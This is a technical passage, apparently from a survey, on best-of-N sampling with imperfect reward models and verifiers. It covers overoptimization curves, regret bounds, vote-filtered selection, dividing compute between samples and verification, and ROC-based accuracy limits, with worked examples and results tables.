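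If scores vary more among correct answers than among wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%, but slowly. Yano and colleagues show that the error falls roughly as N^(−(r² − 1)), where r = σ_c/σ_w, if we ignore factors that change more slowly than a power of N. Under this approximation, when r = 1.2 the error falls as N^(−0.44), so each halving takes about five times as many samples. With a perfect verifier, the error on a single problem would fall exponentially, so the slow improvement here comes from the imperfect verifier, not from differences in difficulty between problems.

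If the two spreads are equal and only the means differ, accuracy still approaches 100% when correct answers have the higher mean, but the error falls more slowly than any power of N.

For the case that rises and falls, Yano and colleagues estimate when the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one. Setting μ_c + σ_c√(2 log N) equal to μ_w + σ_w√(2 log N) and solving for N gives

crossover N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

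If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this is exp(1/0.18), or about 260 samples.

The crossover is not the best N. Accuracy peaks earlier, while the best correct score still tends to be ahead. Take p = 0.5, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. Numerical integration gives:

| N | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 15 | 71% |
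| 100 | 68% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

The peak is at about 15 samples, far below the crossover. Yano and colleagues report that the crossover agreed well with the best N in their simulations, but in this example the two differ more than tenfold. The decline after the peak is gentle at first, so using ten times as many samples loses only a few points here.

### Tests on real reward models

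Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score Brown and colleagues' samples, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers' scores were more spread out. If the scores were normally distributed, the accuracy of choosing the highest-scored answer would eventually fall towards zero in all of that 71% as the number of samples grew.

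Yet average accuracy over all the pairs kept rising. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. One reason may be that a standard deviation measures spread in both directions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the scores that all six reward models gave to wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side. Answers with very low scores increase the standard deviation but are never selected, so they don't reduce accuracy.

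The normal distribution was also often a poor fit. For Pythia-12B on MATH, the scores of wrong answers passed a standard test of normality on 5% of problems with one reward model and 45% with another. Skewed distributions fitted better. The formula for the crossover is therefore only approximate for real scores, but the more general point about top scores doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

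The stopping rule that Yano and colleagues propose needs no answer key. After each new sample, it works as follows:

1. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower component has the wider spread, calculate the crossover.
4. Stop if the number of samples has reached both the crossover and a minimum of 32, and return the highest-scored answer so far.

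The next table gives accuracy for a planned budget of 8,192 samples, with and without the rule. The declining pairs are those on which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking:

| Reward model | All pairs: full budget | All pairs: stopping rule | Declining pairs: N = 256 | Declining pairs: full budget | Declining pairs: stopping rule | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
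| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.9% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 version | 34.3% | 35.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule's main benefit is that it uses a fifth to a third fewer samples. On declining pairs, it recovers part of the loss, but a fixed budget of 256 samples would have done better. This is consistent with a crossover that comes well after the peak.

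The steep falls at N = 8,192 occur partly because the dataset has only 10,000 recorded samples. Accuracy on each pair at this N therefore depends mostly on whether the single highest-scored answer is correct, and it appears to collapse when that answer is wrong.

The rule can also mislabel the two groups. If wrong answers score higher on average but correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy would recover at large N, but stopping early prevents this. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the groups' mean scores differ by at least 1, which reduces the share to 0.4%.

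### Earlier evidence that selection can decline

Cobbe and colleagues saw such a decline in 2021, long before this theory. Their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved accuracy on GSM8K up to about 400 samples per problem, after which accuracy began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier would score highly. They usually used 100 samples, which gave most of the improvement.

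Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to the rise and fall in answer quality. They selected answers with one reward model, the proxy, and measured their quality with a second, the "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of N. This measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the language model's ordinary output.

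For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone if no two candidates have equal scores. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given answer. Selection multiplies the probability of returning that answer by N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned answers, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). For the highest of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, so

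KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. Writing d for its square root, the fitted curve is

gold reward = d(α − βd)

where the reward is measured relative to the unselected answers, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The gold reward there is 1, compared with 0.83 at N = 10 and 0.81 at N = 10,000.

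Because d grows slowly with N, the decline is gradual. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since the reward it predicts eventually falls without limit. It also describes average reward rather than the accuracy of the selected answers, so a value of α or β fitted to one does not directly describe the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger language models gained less from selection than smaller ones, but that the gold reward peaked at about the same divergence for both.

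Reinforcement learning against a reward model follows a different curve, d(α − β log d), which should not be used for best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### How rare scoring errors limit best-of-N

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail at large N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume only that the average squared error of the scores over the language model's own outputs is at most ε². Regret is the true reward of the best answer minus the expected true reward of the returned one. When every answer is either right or wrong, regret is one minus selected accuracy.

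An error of size Δ on an answer that the model gives with probability 1/N adds only Δ²/N to the average squared error, so a bound of ε² on that average allows Δ to be as large as ε√N. With N samples, the chance of drawing such an answer at least once is about 63%. As N grows, best-of-N therefore becomes likely to draw rarer answers, on which the reward model may have larger errors. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to ε√N until it reaches a constant.

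Best-of-N has a better guarantee when N is well chosen. If the correct answer has probability p, drawing about 1/p samples, times a logarithmic factor, keeps regret on the order of ε/√p. With too few samples, the correct answer may not appear, while drawing too many brings in answers with badly wrong scores.

For example, suppose the correct answer has p = 0.1 and a score of 0.95. One wrong answer, which the model gives once in 500 samples, has a score of 1, and all other answers correctly score 0. The average squared error is 0.00225, just below 0.05². Best-of-N succeeds if the N samples include the correct answer but not the overrated one. Its accuracy is 84% at N = 20, peaks at about 91% near N = 40, and falls to 37% at N = 500 and 0.2% at N = 3,000.

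This theory describes the worst case that a bound on the average error allows, and real errors may be less harmful. In Yano and colleagues' tests, most reward models were still gaining accuracy on average at thousands of samples.

### Combining votes with scores

In this example, the overrated answer is rare and the correct one is fairly common, so vote counts could be used to separate them. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the counts as a filter. The method groups the samples by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the votes is below a cutoff, and returns the highest-scored remaining answer. In the example, a cutoff of 7.5% removes the overrated answer and keeps the correct one almost every time at N = 3,000.

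The filter works because it removes the answers whose reward-model scores could be most wrong. Di and colleagues set the cutoff at three quarters of p. With enough samples, the correct answer survives and every surviving answer has a probability of at least p/4. If a surviving answer's score is wrong by Δ, it alone contributes at least Δ²p/4 to the average squared error. This average is at most ε², so Δ is at most 2ε/√p, which does not grow with N.

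With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a surviving wrong answer can score at most 0.32. By the same reasoning, the correct answer must score at least 0.84, so it is chosen. At N = 3,000, the proof shows that the filter has at most a 0.4% chance of going wrong. The guarantee covers every reward model with this average error, including the one in the example, for which best-of-N almost always fails.

Di and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order ε/√p, plus the error in the best answer's own score. They also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can come close, but only if N is neither too small nor too large. Majority voting can fail at every large N, even if the scores are perfect and each vote is weighted by its score, because a wrong answer can be common enough to win despite its low score.

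The analysis also covers users who can submit several answers and need only one to be right. With K submissions, the part of the regret due to the average scoring error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but the part due to the error in the correct answer's own score does not.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with two Qwen models and a reward model trained for mathematics. With Qwen3-4B and a single submission, it beat both voting and best-of-N on GSM8K, MATH and a set of AIME competition problems. As N increased from 100 to 2,000 on AIME, the accuracy of best-of-N tended to fall, the accuracy of voting stayed low, and the accuracy of the combined method stayed roughly level and was the highest of the three from N = 200 upwards.

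The comparison may exaggerate the decline of best-of-N. Di and colleagues scored each distinct answer by averaging the scores of the samples that gave it. Ordinary best-of-N uses the highest of those scores, which helps a correct answer that appears in many samples. Averaging removes that advantage, but an answer that appears only once keeps its score, even if it is high by chance. As N grows, more such answers compete with the correct one.

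Cobbe and colleagues had earlier combined the two steps in the opposite order, taking the highest-scored solutions first and then choosing the most common answer among them. Voting among the top 3 to 5 solutions worked best with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples. This order can protect against a single overrated solution, because one vote rarely decides the result.

Di and colleagues' method is hard to use in practice mainly because the right cutoff depends on p, which a user doesn't know for a new problem. At large N, a cutoff of 7.5% would almost always discard a correct answer with p = 0.05. A lower cutoff keeps more correct answers but needs more samples and admits answers with larger scoring errors. In most of their experiments, Di and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5%, which at N = 2,000 requires an answer to appear about ten times. The method then fails on problems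 with p well below 0.5%, which account for much of the growth in coverage at large N.

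## Dividing a budget between more samples and more verification

Verification uses compute too. Running a unit test may cost almost nothing, but a language model that reasons through a candidate step by step can cost more than the candidate did. If a sample costs g and one verification costs v, then drawing N samples and verifying each of them V times costs

total cost = N(g + Vv)

On a fixed budget, more verification means fewer samples. Suppose that p = 0.05, that samples and checks cost one unit each, and that the budget is 120 units. A single check has T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, the checks on a candidate err independently, and the user accepts a candidate when most of its checks do. The formula for accept-or-reject verifiers then gives:

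| Checks per candidate (V) | Samples (N) | Coverage | Precision ceiling | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 95% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 30 | 79% | 31% | 31% |
| 7 | 15 | 54% | 60% | 43% |
| 11 | 10 | 40% | 82% | 38% |
| 19 | 6 | 26% | 97% | 26% |

With one check, nearly every batch contains a correct answer, but most accepted answers are wrong. With 19 checks, the verifier is almost perfect, but batches rarely contain a correct answer. The best choice is seven checks (V = 7), though V = 5 and V = 9 both give 41%.

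### Random errors and shared errors

This example assumes that the checks err independently, which is optimistic because a judge that has accepted a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again.

Let q be the chance that a single verifier call accepts a particular candidate. The average of V verdicts on that candidate has expected value q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/V). With 50 calls the standard deviation is at most about 7 percentage points, so averaging removes most of the random error. But the average converges to q whether or not the candidate is correct, so if the verifier usually accepts a wrong answer, more calls will not correct the mistake.

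Suppose a correct candidate has q = 0.8 and a wrong one has q = 0.6. With one verifier call per candidate and ties broken at random, the correct candidate wins 60% of the time. With 50 calls each, it wins about 99% of the time. If the wrong candidate has q = 0.9 instead, the correct one wins 45% of the time with one call each and only 8% with 50.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, measured both kinds of error. They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%. They left out training problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because these would have taught the model to judge how hard a problem was instead of looking for errors. They then collected 64 solutions to each problem and 64 verdicts on each solution. Taking the majority verdict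 raised accuracy until it levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining failures to the verifier's bias, which more verdicts can't remove. These failures also occurred on easier problems, including one that the solver got right 67% of the time, where the verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

### When repeated checks lower the ceiling

As V grows, a majority vote accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it. This can raise both T and F, so its effect on the precision ceiling depends on which rises by the larger factor.

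Iyengar gives the exact condition, which follows from the fact that, for a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of T to F. Write T_V and F_V for the two rates when the verifier takes the majority of V calls, with V odd. The majority has a lower ceiling than a single call exactly when

F_V / F_1 > T_V / T_1

The condition is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1, provided the rates are positive. An increase in F does not guarantee that it holds, because T may have increased by a larger factor.

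For example, suppose p = 0.3 and many repeated checks raise T from 0.84 to 0.90 and F from 0.27 to 0.40. F grows by a larger factor than T (1.48 versus 1.07), so the ceiling falls from 57% to 49%.

These rates would arise if 90% of correct candidates had q = 0.9 and the rest had q = 0.3, while 40% of wrong candidates had q = 0.6 and the rest had q = 0.05. The ceiling then changes with V as follows:

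| V | T | F | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 59% |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.40 | 49% |

Repeating the check a few times helps because it corrects accidental mistakes on clear cases, but with many repeats the vote accepts nearly all of the wrong answers with q = 0.6, which a single call rejects 40% of the time. An experiment that stopped at three checks would therefore miss the decline.

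Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using released verdicts from eight language models acting as judges. Each call went to a judge chosen at random, and the test compared one call with the majority of nine:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in F | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in T | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
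| Average ceiling | about 72% both times | 57% to 64% |
| Change in selected accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +4.8 at N = 64 |

The judges therefore met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Still, nine calls did almost no harm there beyond using more compute, because the condition determines the direction of the change but not its size. Asking one judge nine times might be worse than asking a mixed panel, since a single judge repeats its errors.

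### Voting against generated verifications at equal cost

For problems with short final answers, majority voting needs no verifier, so V is zero and the whole budget goes to samples. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with a generative verifier, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They averaged V verdicts on each candidate and returned the one with the highest average.

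The same model generated and verified solutions, so each token took the same compute in both roles. Compute for N solutions with V verifications each was counted as N(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. The ratio λ was 2 for two smaller models fine-tuned on verifications written by GPT-4o, and 1 for models that were only prompted to verify.

At the same number of samples the verifier looks far better. On MATH, with 32 verifications per candidate, it matched voting with a quarter as many samples. But each of those samples then costs as much as 65 unverified ones. The comparison at equal compute came out differently:

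| Model and verifier | Task | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | | 2.5% | 256 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
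| QwQ-32B (reasoning model), prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Voting was the better choice at small budgets in every case, but its accuracy on MATH stopped improving at around 128 samples. Spending additional compute on generated verifications then raised accuracy further, especially on hard problems. The relative improvement was as much as 30% on the most difficult level of MATH.

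Some of the gains are too small to mean much. A 2.5% gain is fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions and less than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The compute ratios also depend on λ, which Singhi and colleagues set from the maximum lengths they allowed, not the lengths the models actually wrote. Better verifiers would also change the best split between samples and verification. On MATH, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model needed up to 16 times less compute than the prompted version to reach the same accuracy.

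### The fitted exponents

A user who does verify has to choose both N and V. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for up to 128 solutions and 128 verifications per solution, using Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. For each compute budget C they found the number of solutions that gave the highest accuracy, and fitted a power law to those optima. They repeated this for the number of verifications and obtained

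best N ∝ C^0.57 and best V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the budget, the user should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions (10^0.57) and verify each one about 2.5 times as often (10^0.39). Someone who does well with 8 solutions and 4 verifications of each would move to about 30 solutions and 10 verifications of each.

The same procedure gave different exponents for two other models on MATH:

| Model | Exponent for N | Exponent for V | Solutions at ten times the budget | Verifications at ten times the budget | Product |
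|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | × 3.7 | × 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | × 5.6 | × 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | × 4.9 | × 2.7 | 13.2 |

In all three, solutions should grow faster than verifications, but by different amounts. If the budget grows 100 times, the number of solutions should grow about 14 times according to the first row and about 32 times according to the second.

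The last column can be used to check the fits. Once V is large, verification makes up nearly all the cost, which is then proportional to NV, so using ten times the budget means increasing NV about tenfold. NV can grow by more than that only while V is small and generating the solutions is still a sizeable part of the cost. The exponents for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B therefore can't hold indefinitely, because following them would eventually exceed the budget. Following the exponents for Llama-3.1-8B would leave some of the budget unspent.

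The optima are also hard to locate precisely. In the example at the start of this section, raising V from 5 to 9 changed accuracy by about two points, less than the sampling error on 128 problems. Small errors in measured accuracy can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way.

There is also no reason to expect the exponents to be universal. The best N depends on how quickly coverage grows, which depends on the distribution of problem difficulty. The best V depends on how much of the verifier's error is random. If every call on a candidate gave the same verdict, one call would be best at any budget and the exponent for V would be zero. The exponents are more useful as evidence that both N and V should grow with the budget than as a way to set them for another model or task.

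### Larger grids of solutions and verifications

Shi and Jin also used their verifier to choose answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the verifier judged each solution up to 64 times. Their selection rule pools the verdicts on all solutions that reach the same final answer. If n of the N solutions give an answer and r is the share of verdicts accepting them, the answer's score is

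r − 0.1 × log(NV) / (nV + 1)

The second term penalises answers that have had few checks. Suppose one answer appears once in 256 solutions and passes every check, while another appears 100 times and passes 90% of its checks. With one check per solution, the rare answer scores 0.72 and the common one 0.89, so the common answer is selected. With 64 checks per solution, the penalty nearly vanishes and the rare answer is selected, scoring 0.99 to the common one's 0.90.

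A single solution was right 54.2% of the time, and voting levelled off at 70%. With 256 solutions and 64 verifications of each, the rule reached 83.3%, while coverage was 93.3%, a difference of three problems. Four problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and the verifier found it for one of them. The other three required spatial reasoning, and Shi and Jin had trained the verifier from a model that was weak at it.

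This best result took 256 × 65 = 16,640 model responses per problem. The most efficient path to it alternated between adding solutions and adding verifications, but added solutions more often. Shi and Jin's explanation is that correct answers to hard problems are rare, so the verifier has no correct answer to find until the solver has made enough attempts. Adding solutions more often agrees with the direction of the exponents in the previous subsection, though the benchmark here is harder and the verifier much stronger.

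Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tried a similar scale without training a verifier. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 responses to each question and then checked each response 50 times. In each check it rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the three best responses scored within 5% of one another and disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. A cheaper version used the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks. The number of correct answers was:

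| | AIME 2024, second exam (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 responses, checked by Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 responses, checked by Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

One AIME problem shows how verification can beat voting. Of the 200 responses, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The checks accepted the correct response 98% of the time and the common wrong answer 36% of the time.

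The full method checks each of 200 candidates 50 times per AIME question. At about 13,000 tokens per check, this takes 130 million tokens, which cost about $650 at the time. Running ten checks per candidate first and dropping the weakest candidates reduces the cost to about $200. Combining this with using Flash for the checks reduces it to $12.

The table also allows a rough comparison at equal cost, because verifying with Flash costs about as much as voting over 500 responses. Voting over 1,000 responses, twice that number, did worse than verifying with Flash on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, about the same on LiveBench Math, and slightly better on MATH. These results are tentative because each figure comes from a single run and AIME has only 15 questions.

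Part of the gain came from comparing responses in pairs, rather than from averaging more verdicts. Without the pairwise comparisons, the method solved 457 MATH problems, fewer than voting did. Comparing two responses shows the model where they disagree, and so where to look for a mistake, which repeatedly checking one response on its own does not.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the selection factor, meaning accuracy on questions where at least one response was correct, rose with N even with V fixed at 50. They call this implicit scaling and suggest that a larger batch is more likely to contain a correct response that is also well written and easy to verify. To reduce noise, they excluded questions that voting over 200 responses answered correctly, so the finding describes problems on which the most common answer is wrong. It may not hold for a verifier that gives its highest scores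 to wrong answers.

### Different verifiers instead of repeated calls

Repeated calls to one verifier share its mistakes, so a user could instead spend the same compute on several verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces *Weaver*, a method that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. It first turns each verifier's scores into accept or reject verdicts and discards the least informative verifiers.

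The remaining verifiers should not count equally, but measuring each one's T and F directly would take many labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. Let π be the overall share of correct answers. If verifiers i and j err independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

π T_i T_j + (1 − π) F_i F_j

The left side of this equation is the observed rate of joint acceptance, which can be measured without labels. Each pair of verifiers gives one such equation, and each verifier's overall acceptance rate gives another, so an optimiser can find the values of T and F that fit best. Labels are needed only to estimate π and to set the score thresholds. When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are then multiplied by that verifier's T/F, and when it rejects one, they are multiplied by (1 − T)/(1 − F).

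Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, with these results:

| | One sample | Voting | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

The weights matter a great deal, since an unweighted average of ten reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard reached only 69.1%. The amount of labelled data also matters. The average score was 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, which is close to the figure in the table. On GPQA Diamond, the difference was more than 5 points.

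The result on science questions may not carry over to other settings. Iyengar used the released Weaver scores for 646 GPQA questions, a larger set than GPQA Diamond, with answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the highest-scored answer gave about 43% accuracy, lower than a single judge call. On MATH-500, choosing by Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, well above the judges.

Different verifiers also share errors, though less than repeated calls to one verifier do. Combining up to 15 verifiers improved accuracy by as much as 8.5% over the best single one, but each added verifier helped less than the last because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions. Drawing more scores from the same verifier gave smaller gains than adding verifiers.

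The full ensemble uses about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10^18 arithmetic operations) per question, including about one to generate the 100 answers. To reduce this, the Weaver paper trains a 400-million-parameter model to predict the ensemble's combined score. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept 98.2% of the ensemble's accuracy and added 0.57% to the compute used for generation. With v this small, nearly all of the budget can go to sampling. But the small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so a new task would require running the full ensemble again to produce training data.

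### Checking partial solutions

A verifier can also judge a solution before it is finished, so that the generator doesn't waste tokens on an approach that has already gone wrong. Best-of-N checks only complete answers. Beam search checks after every step, usually a paragraph, and continues only the best partial solutions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the number of steps between checks. Each cycle of their method works as follows:

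1. Score all the current partial solutions and keep the best few.
2. Extend each of these without checking, until one step before the next check.
3. Write several alternative versions of the next step for each, and return to the scoring.

Checking every step seemed wasteful because, with one verifier, more than half of the score changes over two steps were below 1% of the score range.

The best interval between checks depended on the generator. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy about 4% higher than checking every step. For Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, checking every step worked best. Longer intervals worked better with larger budgets. The evidence on difficulty was mixed. The harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME problems longer intervals tended to do better at medium and large budgets.

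Chen, Lu and colleagues then chose the interval for each difficulty level and budget on 250 separate problems and tested the choices on MATH-500. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by compute in the paper's relative units:

| Generations per problem | Chosen interval | Check every step | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
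| 64 | 90.1%, 6,145 | 87.0%, 12,010 | 87.6%, 11,952 |
| 128 | 90.1%, 12,290 | 89.3%, 24,021 | 87.4%, 23,904 |
| 256 | 90.4%, 28,189 | 88.8%, 48,042 | 87.2%, 47,808 |

The chosen intervals gave higher accuracy for roughly half the compute. The saving came mainly from dropping weak partial solutions before extending them. Verifying less often saved very little, because checking every step with this verifier takes less than 1% more compute than checking only the final answers. Checking less often would save much more with a verifier that writes out its reasoning. The method also relied on the difficulty labels that come with MATH, which new problems don't have.

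### Choosing the division from a pilot

If the best division depends on the generator, the verifier and the task, a user can measure all three on a small scale first. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, published in October 2026, does this in four steps:

1. Draw a pilot, normally 32 samples for each of a set of problems with known answers, and record the verifier's verdicts.
2. Estimate the difficulty distribution, the verifier's error rates and how strongly repeated verdicts agree.
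3. Predict selected accuracy for every affordable combination of model, number of samples and number of checks.
4. Use the combination with the highest prediction on new problems.

The tests used half of each benchmark for the pilot and the other half for evaluation. The measure was regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice fell short of the best one in hindsight. With the eight judges described earlier, each call costing as much as one answer, average regret was:

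| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The exponent rule, Iyengar's adaptation, starts from one check at the smallest budget. It did well on MATH-500, where extra checks are nearly useless, but less well on GPQA, where they help.

SPLIT only has to rank the combinations correctly, so its choice doesn't change if every prediction is five points too high. With a simulated verifier on MATH, the largest prediction error averaged 11 points, yet regret was only 0.54 points. Always using the strongest model had a regret of 12 points there, but this exaggerates the benefit of a pilot. The smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from that model, so the rule submitted nothing, a mistake that a user would avoid without a pilot. On CodeContests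 with real tests, the same rule had a regret of 0.94 points, compared with 0.62 for SPLIT, and the difference was not statistically significant.

SPLIT can also divide the samples between models. Mixing two models helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because they tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, the predicted gain from mixing was 5 points assuming independent failures and 2.4 points using SPLIT. The actual gain was 1.6 points.

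On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, SPLIT chose how strict a verifier should be. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because rejecting a correct patch left nothing to submit. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. But a version that assumed the same verifier error rates on every issue had a regret of 2.36, so the pilot helped little when the statistical model was wrong. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scored patch with no threshold beat every threshold, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts.

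A plan can also change as results come in. The user can stop sampling a problem at the first accepted candidate without losing accuracy, and use the saved samples on unsolved problems. In simulations based on CodeContests data, reallocating samples this way while also updating the choice of model raised accuracy by 0.56 points over the fixed plan.

The pilot itself takes a lot of compute. For GPQA it covered half of the 646 questions, or about 10,300 answers, with eight verdicts on each. If a verdict takes as much compute as an answer, the pilot used about 93,000 units, enough to answer about 1,450 questions at 64 units each. Iyengar used none of this compute because all the samples and verdicts came from public releases. A user would make up for the pilot's compute only over many similar questions, and on MATH-500 would have gained almost nothing over always using one check. For open-ended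 tasks, labels can cost more than compute because someone has to grade every pilot answer, whereas multiple-choice questions need only an answer key. A new generator also requires new measurements, because a verifier's error rates depend on which model produced the answers.

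## Predicting the accuracy of the selected answer at larger budgets

A pilot measures selected accuracy at small budgets, but a user may want to know whether ten times as many samples would be worth the cost. Forecasts of coverage depend on assumptions about the hardest problems. Forecasts of selected accuracy depend on those assumptions and on how the verifier ranks the few answers it scores highest, and a small sample rarely contains those answers.

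### What the ROC curve determines

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves that the accuracy of the selected answer on one problem depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve T(F), which gives the true positive rate at false positive rate F.

Best-of-N fails when the highest score belongs to a wrong answer. Take one of the N candidates. It is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, let F be the share of the model's wrong answers that score above it. Without ties, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Another candidate scores below this one with probability

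b(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

because a wrong answer scores lower with probability 1 − F and a correct one with probability 1 − T(F). The candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability b(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F and adding up the N candidates gives the chance of failure, so

selected accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ b(F)^(N−1) dF, integrated from F = 0 to F = 1

At N = 2, the integral contains T(F) only to the first power, so accuracy depends on the area under the curve, as in the earlier two-sample formula.

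At large N, b(F)^(N−1) is close to zero unless F is below roughly 1/N, so only the start of the curve matters. Suppose the curve leaves the origin with slope L, so that T(F) is close to LF. Then b(F) is close to 1 − (1 − p + pL)F, the integral is close to 1/(N(1 − p + pL)), and

selected accuracy approaches pL / (pL + 1 − p)

This is the precision ceiling of an accept-or-reject verifier, with T/F replaced by the slope L. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

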